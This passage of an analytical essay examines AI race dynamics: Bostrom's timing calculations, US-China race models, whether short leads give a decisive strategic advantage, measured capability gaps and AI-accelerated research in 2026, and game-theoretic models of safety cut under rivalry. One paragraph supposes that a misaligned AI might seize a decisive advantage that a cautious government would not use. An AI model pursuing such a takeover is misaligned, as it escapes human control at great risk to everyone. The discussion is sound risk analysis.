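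Forethought tentatively concludes that merging the Western projects would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would have no Western competitor with the expertise to expose its abuses, and no commercial need to let outsiders use its best systems. It might give the United States a longer lead and so more time to slow down later, but it might also prompt China to merge its own projects and try harder to steal American models.

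Even if the urn argument is right, it supports racing only indirectly. A race among five developers may produce several draws before anyone wins, and the winner reduces the number of later draws only if it can stop the others. Merging projects or agreeing to a halt would reduce the number of draws directly.

### Delay costs lives

About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a superintelligence might learn to cure. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, therefore thinks that building superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal heart condition than like playing Russian roulette.

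His simplest calculation assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately, instead of never, raises life expectancy if:

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom notes that the risk can also mean the expected share of the population that dies. By the same arithmetic, killing 97 of every 100 people would be worthwhile if the other three lived long enough, which is a good reason not to treat a gain in average life expectancy as sufficient to justify the risk.

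The more realistic choice is between launching now and launching later. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people die in the meantime. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best waiting time for different starting risks and rates of safety progress, including these:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
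|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The reductions are proportional, so a 10% reduction takes a risk of 20% down to 18% after a year. The waits are longest when the starting risk is high and progress is slow but still worth waiting for. Rearranging Bostrom's formula gives the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile:

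acceptable risk = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate afterwards, and r is how fast safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, it is best to launch once the chance of killing everyone has dropped to 19%. If it falls by 50% a year, it is best to wait until the chance is about 3%.

These results depend heavily on the death rate. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5% a year, which corresponds to an average of 40 remaining years if people are equally likely to die at any age. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. Most people alive today are unlikely to die soon, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than the formula implies. With the lower death rate and a 10% yearly reduction in risk, the acceptable risk falls from 19% to about 6%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait grows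 from eight months to roughly a decade.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom raises more basic objections. He points out that Bostrom counts only people alive now, although Bostrom's earlier work helped persuade many people to care about the vast number who might live in the future. Haggstrom also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of everyone dying by 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a gamble, and complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

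Bostrom acknowledges that his models leave out important considerations, including the effect on future generations, and says they don't settle what governments should do. If future generations count, extinction would be a far greater loss than the deaths of people now living, while the loss from a delay would be about the same, so the acceptable risk would be much lower.

Bostrom recommends reaching AGI quickly and then pausing before deploying it fully, rather than racing all the way to superintelligence. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety work to progress fastest in the first months after researchers have the real system to study. He would prefer the front-runner to use up its own lead by pausing, since that requires no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that present leads are a few months. If American and Chinese projects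 were about equally advanced, he suggests that both countries might suspend large training runs for a limited time and let inspectors check.

He also lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause could backfire. Work might move to less scrupulous countries or into secret military programmes. Researchers might keep improving chips and algorithms during the pause, so that capabilities jumped when it ended. A short pause could become a permanent ban. These are serious objections to a badly designed pause, but they aren't arguments for a single winner. A joint project that worked at full speed would save just as many lives.

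### Does it matter which country wins?

Many American supporters of racing care less about speed than about finishing before China. They argue that Western researchers have done most of the work on alignment so far, and that open societies are better at correcting their moral mistakes. Since the United States is ahead, it is also more likely to have a lead long enough to slow down near the end. A Chinese lead would probably be narrow, so both countries would be rushing.

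Each of these advantages is open to doubt. If China's leaders became convinced that AI was dangerous, they might find it easier to impose limits than an American president would. Katzke and Futerman warn that an American victory might end American democracy. *China won't win the AI race* accepts that carefully chosen assumptions can support a case for racing if coordination is impossible. But it calls that case "sloppy" and says that anyone who accepts it should regret the race and look for a way out.

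According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the United States had about ten times as much computing power as China in late 2025, and the gap was growing. A country that far ahead can adopt some safety rules without losing the race.

A model from 2024 puts numbers on the choice. It is a Monte Carlo model, which means that a computer draws the uncertain inputs at random from plausible ranges, calculates the result and repeats this many thousands of times. The model compares racing against China with leaving China to build transformative AI alone. It gives extinction a value of 0. A value of 1 stands for the future that would follow if an international consortium built the technology first, under no time pressure. The average inputs are:

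| Who builds it | Chance of extinction | Value if humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| United States, after a race | 10% | 0.95 |
| China, after a race | 20% | 0.80 |
| China, after the United States abstains | 15% | 0.85 |
| International consortium | 2% | 1.00 |

Racing had a slightly higher average value than abstaining (0.754 against 0.722), which surprised the author. The author then considered a case in which the United States abstained and campaigned for the consortium instead. The campaign scored 0.748, just below racing, with a 10% chance of success, and 0.774 with a 20% chance. The author concluded that campaigning is better than racing if it succeeds at least 20% of the time, but tested only those two probabilities. A straight line between the two results puts the break-even point at about 12%.

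Racing has almost no advantage in the model if extinction is all that matters. A commenter drew attention to the figures of 10%, 20% and 15%. If *w* is the chance that the United States wins the race, racing and abstaining are equally risky when:

10% × *w* + 20% × (1 − *w*) = 15%

This gives a *w* of 50%. The model's averages imply that the United States wins about 53% of the time, so the risk of extinction is 14.7% with racing and 15% with abstaining. Nearly all of racing's advantage comes from the author's guesses about how good life would be under each winner.

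The 53% figure is doubtful. The author assumed China was a year behind, but drew each country's finishing date separately from a range that covers decades, so the one-year lead hardly affected who won. The author acknowledged this problem. If the United States were certain to win, racing would score about 0.855, and the campaign for a consortium would need slightly more than a 50% chance of success to match it.

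The extinction figures were also meant to reflect what a typical reader might believe, not the author's own view. In a later discussion, the author put the overall chance of doom at about 60%, mostly from race scenarios, and the chance without a race at about 45%. On those figures, racing adds at least 15 percentage points to the risk. To make up for this in the model, the future after a race would need a value of about 1.17, higher than that of the future the consortium would produce.

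The commenter's main objection was that the model assumes China finishes first whenever the United States doesn't race. If China is hurrying partly because America is, an American slowdown might slow China as well. The United States could also go more slowly and still finish first. Suppose, for illustration, that an unhurried American project carries a 5% risk of extinction and wins half the time, while an unhurried Chinese project carries the model's 15%. The slower path then has a 10% risk, and racing can match that only if America is certain to win. The author agreed that the model should include these possibilities. The commenter had built a similar model and found that racing was harmful unless the inputs were badly distorted.

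### What a supporter of racing has to show

Mateusz breaks the case for an American race into four claims:

1. Some possible AI technology would give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
2. It would be good for the United States to be the first to get that advantage.
3. The United States can build this technology under present conditions, and soon enough to justify the cost.
4. Trying to build it is America's best option, even after other countries react.

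People who argue about which country should win are usually defending only the second claim. Someone could agree that an American victory would be much better than a Chinese one and still think that neither country can win decisively, or that trying would provoke a war.

Mateusz doubts that the United States can get such an advantage soon. It was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and still failed to impose the governments it wanted. The gap between the United States and China is much smaller. Supporters of racing answer that recursive self-improvement would create a far larger gap than any in those wars. Mateusz replies that nobody knows how fast that process would go or where it would stop.

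If a decisive advantage is out of reach, a race could leave both countries with more dangerous weapons and neither able to defeat the other, much as in the nuclear standoff. The race could still end in loss of control, because an AI might be able to wreck civilisation even if it couldn't help one government win without unacceptable losses.

Mateusz concludes too quickly that anyone who finds this outcome plausible should probably reject racing. As Katzke and Futerman's example showed, a government may still race if it thinks holding back is riskier. But racing as insurance makes sense only if it doesn't make the disaster more likely, and an American project would make it more likely if it persuaded China to start its own.

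## Does a small lead decide the outcome?

A lead of a few months may matter very little or a great deal, depending on how fast AI improves during that time and how quickly the front-runner's discoveries reach its rivals. Supporters of racing and many of their critics assume that even a lead this short would let the winner overpower everyone else. But a front-runner with far better AI would still have to decide what, if anything, to do to its rivals.

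### What a few months are worth

If capability doubles every *d* months, a developer that is *L* months ahead has a more capable system than its rival by a factor of:

2^(L ÷ d)

A six-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) provides real figures for this formula. It compares closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. It measures capability by the length of task, in human working time, that a model can finish in about half of its attempts. For closed models this length doubles roughly every 5.5 months, and open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind. The ratio is therefore 1.74, so when the best closed model can manage a 12-hour task, the best open-weight model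 can manage one of about 7 hours. Customers may pay extra for a lead of that size, but it would not be enough to conquer a country.

However, the doubling time may not stay fixed. In Bostrom's equation, the rate of improvement equals the effort going into a system divided by the difficulty of improving it. If AI does all the research, so that effort grows in proportion to capability, then capability doubles at regular intervals as long as the difficulty stays the same. If each improvement also makes the next one easier, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

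Say the first doubling takes 12 months, the second 6 and the third 3. However many doublings follow, the total never exceeds 24 months, so the curve shoots up towards infinity at a fixed date. If the front-runner has *T* months left before that date, its system is better than its rival's by a factor of 1 + L ÷ T:

| Time the front-runner has left | Value of a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.25 times |
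| 6 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 7 times |
| 1 week | 27 times |
| 1 day | about 180 times |

The lead looks unimportant for most of this period, then becomes enormous within weeks. Someone who measured it two years before the end could not tell how much it would matter.

No real system becomes infinitely capable, because chips, electricity or good ideas run out first. The laggard follows the same curve, six months behind. If both eventually reach the same limit, the ratio of their capabilities falls back to 1 when the laggard gets there. The front-runner's huge advantage therefore lasts about as long as its original lead, unless it uses that advantage to hold the laggard back.

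Diminishing returns make a lead less valuable. If difficulty rises as fast as effort, capability grows by the same amount each month. A developer with a six-month lead is then twice as capable as its rival after one year, but only 1.1 times as capable after five.

Theft can wipe out a lead in models overnight. A laggard that steals the weights has the same system as the front-runner, though it lacks the unpublished methods and the people who know how to build the next one. It may also have fewer chips. If the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, it could run about ten copies of a model for every copy China ran. Chip shortages slow everyone's progress, which makes each month of lead worth less, but they also stop a laggard from making full use of a stolen model.

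### Bostrom's case for a single winner

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it to form a "singleton", a single decision-maker strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems. His answer depends largely on how the length of takeoff compares with the gap between projects. KatjaGrace reports that in the historical cases he considers, the leading project was between a few months and a few years ahead of the next. The first project will probably finish takeoff before the second begins if takeoff lasts only days, but several projects will go through it together if it lasts decades.

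Intermediate cases are harder to judge. The second project may begin its takeoff before the first has finished and still be far too weak to compete when the first reaches superintelligence, as in the last rows of the table above. Bostrom also expects the gap to depend on how fast ideas spread and whether governments seize or regulate the leading project. AI might help a project stay ahead by solving the problem of human employees who defect to a competitor or leak what they know.

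A front-runner can't expect to pull far ahead until it reaches what Bostrom calls the crossover, the point after which most of the effort to improve the AI comes from the AI itself. KatjaGrace notes that before the crossover, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world. The rest of the world is therefore probably improving at a similar speed.

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote a reply for the reading group, thinks that small groups rarely get a decisive advantage from new technology. A small group with a better method still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. It usually sells or licenses the technology, because an invention earns more when more people use it. In wartime it might share only with allies, but the allies would form a few large factions. Christiano estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would need to become about 10,000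 times as productive to outcompete everyone else.

One reader objected that the team wouldn't need to outproduce the whole world, since it could concentrate on overpowering the armies or steal what it needed. Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant company's property than to let it rob everyone else. But he described one way a small group could win: if AI research suddenly became the world's most important resource, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. The shift would have to surprise everyone, or others would have bought into AI research beforehand.

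Christiano's numbers date from 2014, and the leading AI companies now spend many times $1 billion. By the same reasoning, a company spending $100 billion would need only a 100-fold gain. But governments can watch large projects much more easily, as Bostrom observed, and they are more likely to confiscate what a company has once they know about it. An AI could also be more capable than all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, if its copies worked for thousands of different owners.

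### Could a slow takeoff still have one winner?

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project could become able to take over the world without a sudden jump in AI capabilities. He accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast, and still gave this outcome at least a 30% chance.

He argued from military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships appeared. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the entire world of 1910. A country 30 years ahead of everyone else could therefore have conquered them, but no country ever got so far ahead, because technology leaks out of a whole economy. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out.

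If progress runs 10 to 100 times as fast, the necessary lead shrinks from 30 years to between 0.3 and 3 years. Kokotajlo thought a company could keep its secrets for that long. He argued that people and institutions would leak at roughly their usual speed even while research accelerated, and that investors would fund the company, so it wouldn't have to sell its discoveries. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb.

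Projects that are behind might pool their research to catch up. Kokotajlo replied that AI progress depends on a few exceptional people talking face to face, and that this is harder to share than goods. He added that a successful coalition would itself be a single project with a decisive advantage. He concedes a lot with this second reply, because supporters of racing don't usually mean that a coalition of most of the world should win.

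A few months later Kokotajlo noticed a mistake in his own argument that his critics had missed, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the front-runner has 90 ideas that its rival lacks. If the rival discovers 30 ideas a year, it is three years behind. If everyone then works ten times as fast, the rival discovers 300 a year and is less than four months behind.

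He compared the two projects to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. If every project keeps all its discoveries secret, the distance between the cars grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. If 90% of the front-runner's new ideas come from public research, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in time becomes much smaller.

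If capability doubles once a year, a front-runner with a six-month lead is 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If progress becomes twelve times as fast and the lead shrinks to two weeks, the front-runner is still 1.4 times as capable. Faster progress makes a lead decisive only if the front-runner produces a large share of the new progress itself and keeps it secret.

One reader thought the correction only changed the odds, since a slow takeoff could still produce a winner. Kokotajlo considered it more serious, and wrote that the corrected argument nearly supported the opposite conclusion for a takeoff spread across many developers. He still thought a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a multi-year takeoff would probably gain a decisive advantage.

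Kokotajlo also reported that he and Christiano agreed more than he had realised. Christiano thought a major country could plausibly pull ahead and win a war easily, and had doubts only about whether companies and other small groups could. Kokotajlo answered that a company could gain control of its government without fighting it, through lobbying and activism that AI would make far more effective.

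### What would the winner do to its rivals?

A lead is temporary by default, because a laggard that keeps working eventually reaches the level that made the front-runner so powerful. The front-runner must make its advantage permanent before then. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern asks supporters of racing how they would do this. Gwern imagines that the United States builds AGI a year or two before China, and that China's leaders then realise their mistake, declare an emergency and start a crash programme of their own, and asks, "Then what?"

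Gwern lists several things the United States could do with a small lead over China. It could destroy the Chinese programme by hacking it, or ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland. It could share the technology to placate China. Or it could do nothing and have a year of very fast economic growth before the Chinese systems arrived.

Air strikes on a nuclear power could start the war everyone wanted to avoid, and a major cyberattack might too. China could veto any Security Council resolution approving such attacks. Sharing the technology is a form of cooperation, which the two countries could have tried before racing. A year of growth leaves the original problem unsolved. Gwern doesn't accept "ask the AGI" as an answer either, because the AGI may only suggest a plan that people have already refused to carry out.

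A supporter of racing could reply that superintelligence might find a way to disable rival projects without killing anyone. It might, but nobody can yet describe such a method, so a project can't rely on finding one. Kokotajlo suggested in 2019 that a project with an aligned AI could help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects instead of taking over the world. This is at least a plan for ending the race, but it would need either China's consent or enough force to impose the ban without it.

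The closest precedent is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted from July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international organisation. The Soviet Union refused because the communist countries could be outvoted in the United Nations, according to one of KatjaGrace's readers. The monopoly didn't stop the Soviet Union from tightening its control over Eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin in 1948.

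Readers in the same discussion disagreed about whether the United States could have used its bombs to dominate the world. One thought it could have attacked Soviet cities with the few bombs it had and built more while the Soviet Union was in disarray. Another doubted this would have worked, because there were no long-range missiles, the bombers might not have got past Soviet air defences, and Stalin might have responded by seizing the rest of Europe. Others pointed out that keeping control would have been much harder than winning it, and that no small group of Americans could have taken power for itself this way.

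The United States therefore either had no decisive advantage or had one and chose not to use it. Gwern mentions the mathematician John von Neumann, who wanted to bomb Moscow immediately. That could in theory have preserved American supremacy, but the United States was never going to do it. Gwern thinks the country would have been better off not putting itself in that position. By the time the bomb was ready, it was clear that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival project.

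Two differences between AI and nuclear weapons make a small lead in AI more likely to decide the outcome, and one makes it less likely. Sabotaging a data centre is less horrifying than destroying a city, so a government in the lead might be more willing to do it. An AI lead could also widen on its own, because AI could help design better AI. But China already has nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union did not have in 1945, so it could threaten to retaliate.

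Who decides whether to use the lead may matter even more. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would be more likely than a group of people to use a decisive advantage. As one reader explained, a government offered a 50% chance of ruling the world and a 50% chance of destruction would probably refuse, but an AI that didn't mind risk might accept. A lead that is nearly useless to a cautious government could therefore be decisive for a misaligned AI. This is a problem for the idea that a careful winner would stop everyone else, because the more careful the winner is, the less likely it is to attack a rival's project.

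### How large are the leads in late 2026?

The leads among the top American companies are very small. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Google's new model 53 points on an index of AI capability, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's previous large model had scored 30, so Google caught up with a single release. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on a separate index run by the research group Epoch AI. Both were slightly behind a newer Anthropic model and an OpenAI model, which shared first place.

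The gap with China is larger. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the score of each leading open-weight model on 3 December and found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched it. The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The best American one was Amazon's Ergo. Epoch AI has made a similar comparison for the whole of 2026, and a narrower one for cybersecurity:

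| Model that is behind | Gap with the best closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese open-weight model, 3 December | 93 days | Raschka |
| Best American open-weight model, 3 December | 177 days | Raschka |
| Best open-weight models, average since January | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight model at cybersecurity, October | 6–7 months | Mantell and Stewart |

93 days is a rough estimate of how far China is behind. It could be too high, because a Chinese company may have a better model whose weights it hasn't published. It could also be too low, because, as Raschka warns, companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If Anthropic kept a model private for three months before release and Moonshot released its model immediately, the true gap would be about six months.

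The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind when the test questions were public, but 8 to 10 months behind when they were private. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. The larger gap in cybersecurity also matters because hacking is one of the methods a front-runner would be most likely to use against a rival.

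At Mozilla's doubling time of 5.5 months, a 93-day lead amounts to a factor of about 1.5. If capability doubled every month, it would amount to a factor of about 8. Kokotajlo's most extreme estimate of a decisive lead was 0.3 years (about 110 days), and it assumed a world changing 100 times as fast as during the Industrial Revolution. The current leads are far from decisive at the current pace. They could become decisive only if progress accelerated greatly and the leads persisted as it did.

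### Is AI speeding up AI research?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying how fast the company was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on a broad index of capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

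The estimate is fragile. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear right answers. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away if the trend continued.

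If capability doubled twice as fast, a three-month lead would make the leader 2.1 times as capable as its rival, rather than 1.5 times. Keeping the lead at three months would depend on secrecy, and Anthropic is trying to keep its secrets. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". This evidence corresponds to the hoarded ideas in Kokotajlo's model.

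The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), by contrast, found no significant acceleration of Google DeepMind's AI research process as a whole. AI had automated some parts of the work, but people were still involved. If the overall pace hasn't changed, extra months of lead give Google no more advantage than they did a year ago.

OpenAI's agents do three days of work for every day that its human researchers do, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI warns that the overall pace of research probably won't keep up with such figures, because research has many possible bottlenecks. For example, if coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole job takes 55% as long as before, so research goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double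 the speed. Readers of a post by Thomas Kwa of METR discussed the same limit.

Choosing which experiments to run is another possible bottleneck, because each experiment uses scarce computing power. Suppose the front-runner's newest model needs half as many experiments as its previous one to reach the same result. A laggard that has only matched the previous model would get half as much out of each chip, so a chip shortage would slow it more than it would slow the front-runner.

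Doing a researcher's whole job is harder for AI than speeding up parts of it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes that it can't, based on early evidence from InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues from two case studies that agents succeed mainly on narrow tasks whose results are easy to check.

If people still supply most of the important new ideas, rivals can get those ideas by hiring those people or reading their papers. A lead is then less secure than if the ideas came from a model only the front-runner could use.

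So far, faster progress doesn't seem to have lengthened the leads. Google caught up with OpenAI in the same autumn that it reported no significant acceleration. The best-known Chinese open-weight releases have also followed the American models they matched more and more closely. By Raschka's count, DeepSeek-R1 came 130 days later, Kimi K3 95 days and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64. Three releases are weak evidence of a trend, but Kokotajlo's corrected model predicts shrinking gaps when progress speeds up and most ideas still spread. At Anthropic's new pace, 64 days may represent about as much progress as 120 days did before.

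## How does rivalry change the effort put into safety?

A lead too small to decide the outcome may still affect safety, because a front-runner with a rival close behind has little time for testing. Game theorists have built simple models of this pressure. The models show which parts of the "best case looks like worst case" argument follow from rivalry alone and which need extra assumptions, but they can't predict how dangerous a real race would be.

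### The basic race

Most later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is:

score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The other teams' precautions don't affect the risk of disaster, because only the winner switches on its AI.

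A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind who wins safely. At 0.4, it considers a rival's safe victory 40% as bad as a disaster, and at 1, it considers the two equally bad.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the front-runner is ahead by *D*. If the front-runner chooses safety *s*, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a safety level slightly below *s* − *D*. The laggard would then win, with a payoff of about *s* − *D*. If it lets the front-runner win instead, its payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore gives up when:

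s − D ≤ (1 − e)s

This simplifies to *s* ≤ *D* ÷ *e*. The front-runner wants to be as safe as possible without being overtaken, so it chooses:

s = D ÷ e (or 1, if D ÷ e is more than 1)

The chance of disaster is whatever remains:

| Lead (*D*) | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.4 | Enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 88% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The lead is a fraction of the delay that complete safety would cause. If complete safety would delay a team by 12 months, a lead of 0.2 is about ten weeks. At full enmity, the front-runner can delay for safety by no more than its lead. At lower enmity it can delay longer, because the laggard would rather lose to a fairly safe rival than win with a dangerous system.

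The formula makes precise the claim that a good race and a bad race look alike. It has no term for the front-runner's character, and the enmity in it is the laggard's, because the calculation only finds the point at which the laggard would give up. A front-runner that bore its rival no ill will would have to cut its precautions just as far.

The formula gives the most safety that a front-runner can maintain and still win, and a reckless one might choose less. With a lead of 0.05 and full enmity, the most careful front-runner runs a 95% risk, barely less than the 100% risk run by one that takes no precautions. With a lead of 0.5, the risks are 50% and 100%, so it matters a good deal which of them is ahead. Premise 4, that a careful developer has to give up most of its care to win, therefore holds in this model when the lead is small and gets weaker as the lead grows.

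Both teams would be better off if neither cut safety. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the front-runner's payoff is 0.5 and the laggard's is 0.3. If both took full precautions, the front-runner would still win by 0.2, but the payoffs would rise to 1 and 0.6. However, the laggard could then win by cutting its safety to just under 0.8, which would raise its payoff from 0.6 to nearly 0.8. An agreement would need some way to prevent this.

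### More rivals and more information

Because real teams don't choose their leads, Armstrong and colleagues calculate the average risk by giving each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than corner-cutting. They then compare three situations. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. In the second, each team knows only its own capability, and in the third, each team knows every team's capability.

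The first case has a simple solution. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning is worth *e* × *s* more than losing. But the team also makes its own system more dangerous, which matters only if it would have won anyway. With *n* teams, that happens one time in *n*. The gain and the loss balance when:

s = µ ÷ (e × n)

Putting µ = 2 into the formulas for all three cases gives these chances of disaster:

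| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk, because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability, and each extra competitor makes the others hurry. This is a second reason to prefer fewer projects. The first was the urn argument, that each new project is another chance of drawing a misaligned AI, which holds even if no project is in a hurry.

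Adding teams can instead lower the risk when capabilities vary widely and each team knows only its own. With µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1%. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

A stranger result is that knowing other teams' capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. When capabilities are secret, a strong team assumes it is probably well ahead and takes precautions, so a disaster is likely only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, even a very strong team cuts corners if it can see that another is nearly as strong. Secrecy isn't always safer, though. With two teams and both µ and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 67% if each team knows every team's capabilities and 78% if each knows only its own.

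### When the front-runner can lose

In the basic race, the highest score always wins. Research is less predictable than that, and a team with fewer resources sometimes gets there first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck to the model. They have two states in mind, competing to build a dangerous military technology such as a new biological weapon or a powerful AI system. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, its chance of winning is:

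exp(m × own k) ÷ [exp(m × own k) + exp(m × rival's k)]

Here *m* is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. If *m* is 0, the winner is random. As *m* grows without limit, the leading state becomes certain to win, and the model becomes the basic race.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up some safety then buys more. The effect is easiest to see when the two states are exactly equal and know it. Each will win half the time. If one of them gives up a tiny amount of safety, its chance of winning rises by *m* ÷ 4 times that amount, and winning is worth *e* × *s* more than losing. Balancing this against the extra danger gives *s* = 2 ÷ (*m* × *e*), again with a maximum of 1. At full enmity:

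| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance of winning with a net lead of 0.2 | Safety chosen by two equal states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 1 |
| 4 | 69% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 88% | 0.2 |
| No luck at all | 100% | 0 |

In the basic race, two equal rivals that hate each other always end in disaster, because even the smallest cut in safety is enough to win. If luck plays a large part, they can avoid disaster, because neither gains enough from cutting corners to make it worthwhile.

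Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with the first atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much closer to a bomb a given effort would bring them. Physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb was feasible. American spending rose steeply, and the United States eventually carried out the first test, although Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This fits the model, but the United States was also at war, and calculations made before the test had shown that igniting the atmosphere was very unlikely.

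Luck also changes the effect of information. Learning where a rival stands can lower the risk if the two are far apart, since the laggard may give up and the front-runner can relax, but it can raise the risk if they are close. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, compared with its own 40. Better information might have prevented that rush. By contrast, the United States did not treat its satellite programme as urgent until it learned from the launch of Sputnik that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead. It then hurried, and launched a satellite four months later.

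The two papers disagree about which effect is stronger. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that between bitter rivals, public knowledge is at least as dangerous as private knowledge, and often more so. Emery-Xu and colleagues reach the same conclusion only for very decisive races. With an enmity of 0.9 and moderately varied capabilities, they find that public knowledge is more dangerous when *m* is above 6 and safer below that.

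The difference comes from who takes the risks. With public knowledge, the danger comes from close rivals, who quickly become more careful as luck starts to matter. With private knowledge, much of it comes from weak states that gamble because they suspect they are behind. A larger role for luck restrains these states less than it restrains close rivals, and it gives them a better chance of winning with unsafe systems. The papers do agree that states are safest, or at least no less safe, when they don't even know their own capabilities.

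Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness about capabilities is best early on, when progress is uncertain, and secrecy is better near the end. This would be hard to put into practice in AI. Companies currently publish benchmark scores with almost every release, so if progress accelerated sharply, the race could become decisive after they had all revealed their positions in it.

### How careless development spreads

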